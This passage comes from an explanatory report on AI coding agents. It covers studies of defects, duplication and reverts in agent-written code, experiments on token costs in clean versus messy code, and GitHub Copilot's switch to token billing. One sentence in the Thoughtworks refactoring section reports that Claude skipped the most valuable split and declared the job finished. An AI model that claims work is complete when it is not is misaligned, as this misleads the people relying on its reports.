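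The choice of agent may matter too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often projects later reverted, or undid, pull requests from five agents and from people. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin. Teams may give different agents different kinds of work, so these rates are not a direct ranking of quality. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Agarwal and colleagues' data end in November 2025, so neither study covers the agents that companies use in late 2026.

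### Speed and stability in companies

For companies, the best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software. It measures throughput (how quickly and how often teams release changes) and instability (how often releases fail or require unplanned repairs). In its 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability.

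DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025. This time, people who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput, but still reported higher instability. DORA found no sign that AI adoption reduced the harm instability does to products or weakened instability's link with burnout. It was testing some engineers' argument that instability matters less when a team can fix its mistakes quickly.

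Respondents were more positive about the code itself, with 59% thinking AI had improved their code quality and 10% thinking it had made it worse. They were giving opinions, while He and colleagues counted warnings and measured complexity, which may explain why the survey and the Cursor study appear to contradict each other. People can misjudge such effects. The survey report cites a METR study in which AI tools slowed developers by 19%, although the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

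DORA's measure of AI adoption is also subjective. It combines how much people rely on AI, how much they trust it and how often they turn to it when they have a problem. The survey compares different people at one point in time, so it cannot show that AI caused the instability. 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode, so the results are mainly about chatbots and code completion.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) adds no new survey but tries to put a price on instability. In its illustrative example, a company goes from 50 releases a year, of which 5% fail, to 56 releases, of which 6% fail. If each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, the annual cost rises from

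50 × 0.05 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000

to

56 × 0.06 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000.

The number of releases rises by 12% and a larger share of them fail, so the cost of failures rises by 34%. DORA sees the instability as part of a temporary dip before larger gains. Nearly the opposite happened in the Cursor projects, where development sped up at first but the gain soon faded. DORA's report includes no measurements of how long such a dip lasts, and Google, which runs DORA, also sells AI coding tools.

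More recent figures come from companies that sell tools to software teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, summarises data Faros AI had gathered from 22,000 developers by May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes data from more than 22 million automated build and test runs on CircleCI's service. By August, the success rate on main branches, which hold a project's shared code, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken branches sooner. Yet most teams were not delivering software any faster. They were starting more work, but reviewing, checking and merging it had not become correspondingly easier.

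## What became of the problems in 302,600 AI-written commits

Unlike the Cursor study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) traced problems to individual commits by AI assistants, then checked how many remained in the latest version of the code. It found 484,366 problems, most of them minor, in about 302,600 commits. Of the problems that could be tracked, 22.7% were still there. The study has no comparable figures for commits by people.

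### From a commit to a list of problems

Many AI tools can be identified from their commits, which may come from a Copilot account, carry an Anthropic email address, or end with a line that names an assistant as co-author. Liu and colleagues searched GitHub's public activity records for these signs, then scanned the full history of each project they found. They kept projects with at least 100 stars and source code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and limited the sample to the five assistants with more than 10,000 commits: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. This left 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history).

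Two of the researchers checked 99 commits by hand and found that each one named the right assistant. But a person may have written part of a co-authored commit, and the study misses any AI code that nobody labelled.

For each commit, the researchers ran static analysis on the changed files before and after the change. They counted a problem as introduced if it appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed. They also matched problems across the two versions, so that an old problem did not look new just because added lines had pushed it down the file. Finally, they analysed the latest version of each file and counted a problem as surviving if they found it there with similar code around it.

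One example comes from librealsense, Intel's software for its depth cameras. Copilot tidied up a test script by replacing a value with a named constant, but it never defined the constant. The maintainer added the missing line more than three weeks later:

```python
# After Copilot's commit
time.sleep(DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC)

# After the maintainer's repair
DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC = 3
time.sleep(DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC)
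```

Python looks up a name only when it runs the code that uses it, so the script could start normally and then stop with an error at this line. Under Liu and colleagues' method, this is a correctness problem that Copilot introduced and that did not survive.

### Mostly code smells

| Type of problem | Problems introduced | Share of all problems | Commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
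| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

Overall, 9.1% of commits introduced at least one problem. The rate was lowest for Copilot (7.5%) and highest for Gemini (14.8%), with Devin, Cursor and Claude in between. An earlier version of the paper gave a rate above 15% for every assistant, but those figures cannot be shares of all commits, because the totals in the same version give an overall rate of 8.7%.

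The problems were heavily concentrated in some commits. Commits with any problem had 17.5 on average. In the 23 repositories without survival data, the paper's totals imply that just 47 commits account for 19,466 problems, an average of more than 400 each. The total of 484,366 problems is therefore a poor guide to a typical commit. It also includes false alarms, which made up 14 of the 99 problems the researchers checked by hand.

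The most frequent problem was code that catches every kind of error at once, with 41,374 cases. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a step that loads a file and, if anything goes wrong, continues without a message. Static analysis treats this as a smell because the program still runs. But it resembles the changes in error handling that predicted later failures in CodeThread, so it may do more harm than other smells, such as an unused variable. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

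### Which problems survived

Liu and colleagues could track 464,900 of the problems, of which 105,364 were still in the latest version.

| Time since the commit | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of problems that remain hardly depends on their age, which suggests that most either disappear within weeks or stay for a long time. If developers removed problems at a steady rate, a smaller share of the older ones would remain. The inference is only rough, since each row covers different commits.

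Individual cases fit that pattern loosely. A developer fixed the ArchiveBox problem within hours, after cubic's AI review tool commented on the change. In firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin passed a variable that did not exist, and the mistake lasted 42 days. Another Devin commit, from December 2024, requests data from a web service without a time limit, so the program could wait forever for a reply, and that code is still there.

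The overall survival rate of 22.7% also depends heavily on which commits are counted. The accuracy scores reported for a hand-checked sample of 99 problems imply that about half had survived, though the sample may have come from only a few commits. The automatic method also misjudged survival in 15 of the 99 cases.

In February 2026, more than 100,000 problems from AI commits remained in the projects. Liu and colleagues present this as growing debt, but nearly half of the commits were less than three months old, so the total grew largely because assistants were writing more code.

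AI commits also removed 439,817 existing code smells, 7,069 more than they introduced. But they introduced more correctness and security problems than they removed, with about 1.5 times as many security problems introduced as removed. The counting rules probably favour the assistants. A new problem counts only if it lies on a changed line, but an old one counts as fixed whenever it disappears from the file, even if the commit just deleted the code around it. Moving a function from one file to another could add the same smells to both totals.

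Whether a problem survives is a poor measure of the harm it does. An unused variable in a file that nobody opens again may never slow anyone down. A problem can also disappear without being repaired, because somebody deleted the file or rewrote the surrounding code so much that the researchers' matching failed. A problem that developers repair may already have caused harm. In Microsoft's Data Formulator, Copilot wrote code that built a database query directly from user-supplied text, which could let an attacker run commands on the database. The maintainer removed that code after several weeks.

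Liu and colleagues did not analyze human commits the same way, so their figures cannot show whether 22.7% is high compared with human code. Earlier research they cite found that smells in human code often persist too.

### Studies that include human code

Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* compares 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people who worked in the same period on projects that agents also contributed to. Among the pull requests with code that Kraishan could analyse, 2.9% of the agents' contained a security smell, compared with 4.6% of people's. Agents wrote passwords or access keys directly into the code less often than people did.

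The agents differed more from one another than they did as a group from people. Security smells appeared in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests and 9.5% of Claude Code's. Part of that difference may be due to size, because longer changes have more room for smells, and Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Codex had a lower revert rate than people and Devin had a higher one, while the other agents' rates were statistically indistinguishable from people's.

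Kraishan concludes that, on these measures, the debt people feared has not appeared within 90 days of a merge. But the revert rates are approximate, because Kraishan identified reverts by looking for later commits that touched a pull request's most-changed file and had a message typical of a revert. Such a commit may have undone somebody else's change to the same file.

The results on later maintenance have a different weakness, which is that the size of the changes alone could produce the gap between Claude Code and people. Kraishan divided the number of later commits to the changed file by the number of lines in the original change. The median was 0.5 commits per 100 lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Three later commits would come to 5.8 per 100 lines after a 52-line change, but 0.6 after a 495-line change.

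Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) looked for bugs instead of smells. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, they compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, from the same Python projects and periods. They identified later bug fixes by words such as "crash" in commit messages, then traced the bugs back with SZZ, the algorithm that Patel and colleagues also used for Foresight-SWE. They divided each project's period of agent use into quarters. In all four, a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's had introduced a bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and it was very small.

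This is evidence against a large rise in bugs, but it does not show that agents are more careful. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a test in which their version of SZZ was correct for only 39% of the changes it flagged as causing bugs. If it errs equally often for both groups, this would make any real difference between them harder to detect. Agents also did a lot of work on documentation, which rarely causes bugs, and the researchers did not match pull requests by task.

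The comparison is also limited to merged changes. Projects merged about 85% of people's pull requests, while the estimated rates for agents ranged from 43% for Devin to 84% for Claude. Reviewers had therefore already rejected a larger share of most agents' work than of people's, and some of that rejected work may have contained bugs. The result applies only to agents' code after human review and doesn't account for the effort of reviewing it.

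### Duplicated logic

Neither comparison would detect when an agent writes a new function even though the project already has one for the same job. Suppose the online shop has a function that works out delivery prices, and an agent adds another for the checkout page. Both are correct at first, but when the shop changes its prices, a developer may update one and miss the other. Tools that look for identical text will not find the duplicate if the agent used different names and a different structure.

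Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this kind of duplication with a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar meanings get similar numbers. They compared every new function in a pull request with all the functions already in the project, and scored the pull request by the similarity of the closest match. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287, which is 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people's.

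Huang and colleagues measured this in only one project, crewAI, using 617 pull requests. The score also tends to rise with the number of functions a pull request adds, because each function is another chance for a close match. They do not explain how they scored pull requests that add no functions. If those counted as zero, agents could have a higher average simply because they add functions more often.

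In a larger set of 3,858 pull requests, Huang and colleagues used another model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's work. They infer that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful, so duplication builds up unnoticed. But they did not check whether reviewers were kinder to the pull requests that contained duplication. Reviewers may also have less reason to get angry with a machine. In addition, the emotion model was trained on general English, not technical discussions.

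A fairer comparison would give agents the same tasks that people had done. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to do this but has no results yet. The researchers will take human fixes made before 2021, restore each project to its state before the fix, have agents attempt the same fix, and run the same static analysis on both versions.

### GitClear's figures on copied code

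The most widely repeated figures on duplication come from GitClear, which sells tools for analysing software teams' code. Its first report in the series, GitClear (2024), covered 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. The next, GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), reports that copied lines rose from 8.3% of all changed lines in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024, an increase of about 48%. The report's page advertises "4x more code cloning", which some pages wrongly repeat as if developers were copying and pasting four times as much.

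The larger multiples, including the eightfold rise that Anderson and colleagues cite, appear to count blocks of duplicated code instead of lines. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, the eightfold figure refers to blocks of five or more lines that duplicate the code next to them. The number of such blocks can grow quickly from a low starting point while most changed lines are still not copies.

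Slides of GitClear's data in LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025) extend the series by a year:

| Share of changed lines | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 40.9% | 44.3% |
| Deleted | 19.9% | 21.5% |
| Moved | 20.6% | 6.9% |
| Copied and pasted | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| Updated | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Found and replaced | 4.0% | 4.3% |

The share of copied lines rose by 76% over these three years, but the shares add up to about 100%, so a fall in one pushes up the others. Excluding moved lines, the copied share rose by about 50%, from 12.1% to 18.2%. The fall in moved lines is the bigger change, and GitClear treats it as a sign that developers are refactoring less.

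The slides have at least one obvious error. They equate 116 million changed lines with 29 million developer-years of work, which would be four lines per developer per year. Elsewhere they give a figure of 70,000 developer-years.

Even accurate shares could not show that AI caused the trend. GitClear compared changes in code with AI adoption figures from developer surveys, without knowing which lines an AI had written. The mix of projects and developers may also have changed over the same years. A study by He and colleagues, which had a control group, found no significant rise in duplicated lines after projects adopted Cursor.

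GitClear has since linked some of its data to individual developers' use of AI. In a January 2026 study, the heaviest users produced four to ten times as much lasting code as non-users, and nine times as much code that they soon rewrote or deleted. GitClear acknowledges on its page *AI Research Background* that the gap in output partly reflects which developers use AI most.

A later study by GitClear and the software company GitKraken covered 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev reports that duplication was 81% higher than before AI and that a quarter of all commits were AI-assisted. If those commits were the same size as the others and caused the whole increase, their duplication rate would have to be more than four times the earlier level:

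0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.24 = 1.81.

That is well above the 1.87 that Huang and colleagues found in crewAI, though they measured duplication differently. AI-assisted commits may be larger than others, or some AI use may have gone unrecorded. People's own code may also have become more repetitive.

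## Experiments on whether messy code raises the token bill

Duplicated or tangled code raises a customer's bill if agents use more tokens to make the same change in it. In the best-controlled experiment so far, agents used 7 to 8% fewer tokens on clean code than on messy code. In a much less controlled one, splitting up an enormous file cut the estimated input tokens per change by 83%. The size of the saving depends largely on how much code an agent opens before it finds what it needs.

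### Where an agent's tokens go

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded eight models attempting each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times. An average task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and nearly all of the extra tokens were input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading earlier text from the cache was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even though cached tokens are discounted. The most expensive single turns were often those that added new text, such as the contents of a file or a test log.

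The same agent could use up to 30 times as many tokens on one run of a task as on another, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept returning to the same files.

Agents are also poor at predicting their own token use. When Bai and colleagues had them estimate it before starting, the estimates were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was 0.39 at best. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, calls this "the fundamental bottleneck for result-based pricing" in Smith's *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (2026). It also makes experiments on code quality difficult, since a few runs can easily show a large saving by chance.

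### Splitting a file of 17,155 lines

A developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks had agents write an application of about 150,000 lines and read almost none of the code. The part that reads and writes the database grew into one file of 17,155 lines, in which every query repeated the same setup. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026) describes what happened when Claude broke that file up in steps.

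Before the first step and after the later ones, a fresh agent received the same request, to add functions for watching an item. The developer recorded how much the agent had read and then threw the change away. Each new agent had no memory of the previous attempts, so it could not get faster with practice as a person would.

| Stage | Longest file (lines) | All database code (lines) | Estimated input tokens per change |
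|---|---|---|---|
| Before refactoring | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 |
| After removing repeated code | 16,469 | 16,469 | 171,251 |
| After moving some code to new files | 7,225 | 16,553 | 107,205 |
| After the last split | 3,695 | 16,608 | 27,360 |

Removing repeated code did not reduce the input. The saving came from moving code into separate files, and the last split accounted for 60% of it. The database code shrank by only 3% overall, so the agent saved tokens by finding the few files it needed and not opening the rest. Cutting the file at arbitrary points would probably have helped less, because the agent would have had to search through the pieces.

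Each change to the database code now needed

159,564 − 27,360 = 132,204

fewer input tokens, worth about 40 cents at $3 per million. The developer forgot to count the tokens spent on refactoring, but knows that all work in that period, including the design of the experiment, used at most five million. The refactoring therefore pays for itself in tokens after at most

5,000,000 ÷ 132,204 ≈ 38 changes.

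The test covered one application and one kind of change, with no repeat runs to show how much the results vary by chance. The token counts are also approximate, because the developer took the number of characters each agent reported reading and divided by four. The first figure equals 37 characters per line of the original file, so the agent apparently counted the whole file as read. If the agent had opened only parts of the file, the true saving is smaller and the payback slower.

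On the other hand, the estimate seems to count each file once, while a real bill includes the charge for rereading it at every later turn. If the agent took another 20 turns at $0.30 per million cached tokens, avoiding those 132,204 tokens would save a further 79 cents.

### Clean and messy versions of the same program

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) reports a much more careful comparison. Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which sells the static-analysis tool SonarQube, and they defined cleanliness by SonarQube's warnings. They built six pairs of codebases. The two codebases in each pair behaved the same but produced different numbers of warnings. For three pairs, agents made clean code messy by copying logic, merging functions and adding code that never runs. For the other three, agents cleaned up messy code. Half of the codebases were private,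 so the model could not have seen them in training.

Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, which made 660 runs. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, so cleanliness made no real difference to success. On clean code it wrote 8.5% fewer tokens, read 7.1% fewer and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The saving in input depended on the kind of task:

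| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Input tokens on clean code compared with messy code |
|---|---|---|
| Changes across several modules | 14 | −10.7% |
| Changes in one very complex function or class | 13 | +1.8% |
| Simple changes where both versions had the same code | 6 | +3.8% |
| All tasks | 33 | −7.1% |

The simple changes served as a check, since clean and messy code should have given the same results there. The 3.8% difference between them gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance, and it is more than half the size of the overall effect. Individual tasks ranged from 47% fewer input tokens on clean code to 44% more. Excluding the simple changes, the clean version used fewer input tokens on 16 of 27 tasks, a split that chance could easily produce. The average saving therefore comes from large savings on some tasks rather than a small saving on most.

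Two of the tasks suggest that cleanup saves tokens when it makes the relevant code easier to find. In BCEL, a Java library, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call named helpers. Agents then used 35% fewer input tokens, although the files were no smaller, because they could search for the right helper by name. In Genie, a system for running data jobs, the cleanup added helpers around the main logic but left that logic as it was. Agents then used 8% more input tokens, since they had more code to look through and nothing had become easier to find.

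SonarSource makes a stronger claim in its marketing than in its paper. Schmitt, Sarkar and Trivedi write in the marketing piece *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage* that the clean side of every pair was measurably less expensive to run. In the paper, agents wrote slightly more tokens on the clean side of two of the six pairs. The company acknowledges that the study was not done by a third party.

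### Why the estimates differ

CodeScene, which sells tools built on its CodeHealth score, gives a much higher figure. According to its page *Unhealthy code is burning your token usage*, agents use up to 50% more tokens to complete the same tasks on unhealthy code. CodeScene also suggests that a team "may spend nearly twice as many tokens as necessary", which is more than the 50% figure implies.

The estimate rests largely on an experiment that did not use an agent. In *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation*, Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026) put each solution to a programming puzzle into a single prompt and had a model write tests for it. The median prompt had 1,492 tokens for the least healthy Java files and 1,028 for the healthiest, which is the 45% increase that CodeScene reports for Java. This measures how much text is in a file. An agent also uses tokens on instructions, test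 logs and other files, and it can skip most of a long file, so its total use need not rise by 45%.

CodeScene also reports that agents refactoring code used around 120% more output tokens on less healthy Java files. But the agents' task was to make the code healthier, so unhealthy code gave them more to do. The figures therefore don't show how many more tokens an ordinary change uses in messy code.

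File size probably accounts for much of the disagreement. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 465 pull requests that other agents had written and fix the problems they found. For pull requests of the same size, each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. Between a typical unhealthy pull request and a typical healthy one, this amounts to 22 to 35% fewer tokens. The additional reading did not lead agents to write more review comments.

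However, the unhealthy files were also far longer, with a median of 2,146 lines against 128 for the healthy ones. Once Gullstrand Heander and colleagues adjusted for length, they could no longer detect any effect of CodeHealth. They argue that poor design raises the cost by making files longer, because code that nobody has divided into sensible units ends up in long files. That is plausible, but a long file of test data would cost just as much to read without being badly designed. In SlopCodeBench, too, the cost of the next checkpoint followed the program's length more closely than its structural erosion.

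This fits the other results. The Thoughtworks refactoring cut the longest file by 78%, and the saving was very large. The two versions in each SonarSource pair had similar amounts of code, and the saving was modest. Pan and colleagues found a difference of about 3% from small changes to small projects.

Token use also varies by chance from run to run. wshoffner.dev's *I Tried to Prove Agent-Readiness Saves Tokens. 52 Runs Later, I Can't* compared Claude Code runs on identical code with and without files that explain the project to an agent, rather than runs on clean and messy code. An early batch of ten runs seemed to show that these files cut the amount of new text the agent read by 42%. But ten runs without the files ranged from 2,554 to 15,417 tokens on the same task, and the averages with the files fell within that range.

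The developer traced the spread mainly to whether the agent opened a 713-line file in full or searched for the relevant part. That choice matters more with longer files, so an agent's habits and the code's organization both affect the bill.

### The cost of a vague request

The quality of the task description may affect the token bill more than the cleanliness of the code. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) reports 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with twelve descriptions of each task and three levels of effort. The fullest description had sections such as requirements, edge cases and worked examples. Cutting it down to a short account of what the user wanted raised the average cost by 29.7%, with no clear effect on the success rate.

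Token use rose on all five tasks, but the increase was 13% on one and 115% on another, so the average is uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 5% to 59%, and the 95% interval just includes zero. The results give some support to Storey's expectation that agents use more tokens when nobody has written down the context they need, though Smékal varied the request and not the project's own documents.

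Concrete examples seemed to help most. Removing examples of the form "given this, when that happens, then expect this" increased the number of turns by 7%, while removing general success criteria had no measurable effect. At low effort, pasting in the output of the failing tests was the cheapest option on four of the five tasks. Most of the benefit of examples disappeared at the highest effort setting, where the model reasoned at length regardless of what the description contained.

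A trial run helped customers forecast the cost of a task. After one run costing about 11 cents, Smékal could predict the cost of the same task with other descriptions and effort levels with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. A better description did not make the cost more predictable from one run to the next.

### What debt adds to a vendor's revenue

With clean code as the baseline, SonarSource's figures mean that agents read about 7.6% more and wrote about 9.3% more on messy code. If the bill rose in proportion, a vendor that charges by the token would earn roughly eight cents more on a change that costs one dollar in clean code. If files were as long as the one at Thoughtworks, the vendor could earn several times as much from what agents read.

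Bills do not always follow token counts, however. Trivedi and Schmitt counted cached and new tokens equally, despite their different prices. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that a 38.4% cut in the text agents received from their tools coincided with a 6.8% rise in cost. Storing and rereading the conversation accounted for most of the bill, and savings early in a run were followed by higher costs later.

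Other things affect revenue far more than messy code does. Raising the effort setting from lowest to highest increased Smékal's average cost per run from 12 cents to 56. Bai and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. Repairs to incorrect code may also add more revenue than messy code does. One extra repair for every twelve changes, at the same price per session, would add as much revenue as the 8% from messy code.

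### Whether agents can refactor the debt away

The five million tokens that Thoughtworks used would cost $15 at $3 per million, which is little for a refactoring of 17,000 lines. The work took about eight hours and ran mostly unattended. But Claude needed a person to tell it what to fix. The developer's usual process already included a refactoring step, but that step had never led Claude to improve the file.

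Claude had a detailed plan, but removing repeated code cut 686 lines instead of the predicted 2,500 or so. Claude made its edits with scripts that often got the indentation wrong. It also skipped the most valuable split and declared the job finished, so the developer had to send it back.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues saw no general improvement in CodeHealth when agents fixed problems that other agents had raised in review. The median change was zero, and the score fell in more pull requests than it rose in.

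Agents use more tokens on refactoring when they have a quality score to aim for. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), agents that could check a file's CodeHealth score as they worked used about 357,000 tokens per effective Java refactoring, compared with 110,000 for agents without the score. The guided agents could make larger improvements when they succeeded, but only 54.8% of their Java refactorings were effective and 68.6% passed the tests. Someone therefore has to check the results, and the token figures don't include that time.

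Trivedi and Schmitt cite an average of about four million tokens for a task on SWE-bench Verified, so a 7.1% saving would be 284,000 tokens per task. If a codebase needed 100 guided refactorings to become as clean as SonarSource's better versions, they would use 35.7 million tokens. By this rough calculation, the savings would offset that after about 126 tasks. A busy team could reach that number within weeks, but in code that rarely changes, the refactoring might never save as many tokens as it used. It makes sense to start with long files that agents open often.

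Almost all the harm to later changes in Pan and colleagues' experiment came from incorrect code, which refactoring cannot fix. If an agent split the online shop's program into short, well-named files, unrated products would still get a score of 0.

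## GitHub Copilot's change to billing by the token

Until 1 June 2026, GitHub charged for its coding assistant, Copilot, by the request, so it earned nothing extra when messy code made the agent use more tokens. It then began charging by the token, which moved the cost of long sessions to the customer. The change also gave GitHub, which Microsoft owns, a possible reason to welcome inefficient agents.

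### From requests to credits

Under the old system, subscribers had a monthly allowance of "premium requests", and light users in effect subsidised heavy ones. When GitHub (2026) announced the change on 27 April, it acknowledged that a quick question and a session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. Willison (2026) points out in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* that requests that used more tokens therefore cut into GitHub's profit margin.

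Copilot now measures use in AI credits, worth one cent each. A session uses up credits according to each model's listed prices for input, output and cached tokens. Subscription prices stayed the same, and GitHub at first planned to include credits worth exactly the price of each plan. Users doubted that this would be enough. Before the change took effect, GitHub (2026) responded with a "flex allotment" of extra credits and a new plan called Max.

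| Plan | Monthly price | Base credits | Flex allotment | Total included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $31 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | $100 | $100 | $200 |

GitHub promises never to change the base credits, but it can adjust the flex allotment as models, prices and efficiency change. Companies pay $19 or $39 per user and receive credits of the same value, which their employees can share. For June, July and August, GitHub raised those credits to $30 and $70.

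At the prices in the earlier example, Pro's $15 covers about 30 of those 20-turn sessions, or 12 sessions of 40 turns. Under the old system, a long session could use as little of the allowance as a short one.

GitHub also stopped letting subscribers continue with a cheaper model after they ran out of premium requests. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, subscribers who run out of credits can now upgrade, pay for more or wait until the next month, and unused credits expire. Code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a developer types, still use no credits on paid plans.

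GitHub said that agents were becoming the normal way to use Copilot and needed far more computing power. It had absorbed much of the rising cost and called the old system "no longer sustainable". It expected charging for use to help keep the service reliable and reduce the need to restrict heavy users. In April, GitHub had tightened usage limits, paused new individual subscriptions and reserved Claude Opus 4.7 for the Pro+ plan. Individual sign-ups were still paused when token billing began (GitHub, 2026).

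Many users were shocked by how fast their credits ran out. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) reports that some used up a month's allowance in less than a day. Others shared estimates from GitHub's tool that put their previous monthly use at thousands of dollars. People with small bills have less reason to post about them, so these reports don't show what happened to a typical subscriber.

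Customers also struggled to predict their bills. In *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026), the analyst Rob Sanfilippo warns that credit use depends on things that are hard to predict and govern, such as the number of tokens processed. Bai and colleagues found that this number can vary widely even between runs of the same task. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* describes subscribers warning each other that reopening old conversations uses up credits quickly.

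### Paid for the attempt

A week before GitHub's announcement, The Next Web's *The question AI providers hope VPs of Engineering never ask* (2026) argued against token billing. The writer speaks for Waydev, which sells software for tracking AI spending and how much AI-written code reaches production. Waydev gains if managers distrust their AI bills, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. A provider earns money on every token a customer uses, whether or not the code passes review or works in production. The provider earns ten times as much from a developer who needs ten prompts to get a function as from one who needs a single prompt. The article calls this "a structural incentive problem" and not a conspiracy.

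Suppose each attempt at a change costs $2 and succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The customer always pays for one attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, has to start again. The expected number of attempts, *N*, is therefore

*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*.

An accepted change costs 2/*p* dollars on average, which is $2.50 if *p* is 0.8 and $4 if it is 0.5. The less reliable agent therefore brings in 60% more revenue per accepted change, provided the customer stays and keeps trying.

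Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that fails a hard task once will often fail it again. Suppose half of a customer's tasks have a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have a 10% chance. The agent still succeeds on half of its first attempts, but the average cost of an accepted change is

½ × ($2 ÷ 0.9) + ½ × ($2 ÷ 0.1) ≈ $11.11.

A sensible customer would give up on most of the hard tasks, or do them by hand, well before spending the average of $20 on each.

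The accusation is hardest to answer when a customer accepts code without knowing that it is wrong. The repair may come months later, as with many of the defects in Foresight-SWE, and the customer may pay a different vendor's agent to make it. By then, it may be hard to tell which vendor's agent caused the defect. The customer also could not see the cost of the repair when choosing between vendors.

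### Why waste may not pay

A lower *p* raises the vendor's revenue per accepted change, but it does not raise total revenue if the customer keeps to a fixed budget. The Next Web cites a median spend of $86 per developer per month, from an index covering 140 companies. At $2 an attempt, $86 buys 43 attempts, which produce about 34 accepted changes if *p* is 0.8 and about 21 if it is 0.5. The vendor receives $86 in both cases. Copilot lets administrators set such a budget for each user.

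Failed attempts also take up reviewers' time. If reviewing each attempt costs $10, the full cost of an accepted change is $12 ÷ 0.8 = $15 with the better agent and $12 ÷ 0.5 = $24 with the worse one. Only $1.50 of the extra $9 goes to the vendor. To match the better agent's total of $15, the worse agent's vendor would have to pay the customer $2.50 for every attempt. A customer who can see the failures therefore has a strong reason to switch.

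Users can switch models or tools fairly easily. Copilot offers models from several companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that some users were trying cheaper ones, such as DeepSeek, through other tools. Vendors also compete on the cost of a whole task. Cross (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Gains Autonomous Agent Capabilities* that GitHub, citing its own benchmarks, advertises Copilot Fusion Max as coming within two points of Claude Code on a coding index at roughly half the cost per task. Such benchmarks reward vendors for avoiding failures that the tests detect, so they protect less against hidden defects.

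A shortage of computing capacity also makes waste less attractive to vendors. When a vendor's computers are fully occupied, one customer's wasted tokens use capacity that the vendor could have sold to another. GitHub was in roughly this position in the spring, when it was turning away new subscribers. This deterrent weakens as capacity grows, and GitHub (2026) began reopening sign-ups on 1 September to companies that pay by card or PayPal.

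GitHub has also worked to reduce its customers' token use. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes four changes that it tested by giving them to some users and not others:

| Change | Reduction in credit use |
|---|---|
| Shorten repetitive output from builds, tests and installations | 5.5% |
| Stop adding line numbers when the agent reads a file | 3.1% |
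| Shorten the instructions for launching other agents | 2.9% |
| Deliver the results of background work without an extra turn | 2.3% |

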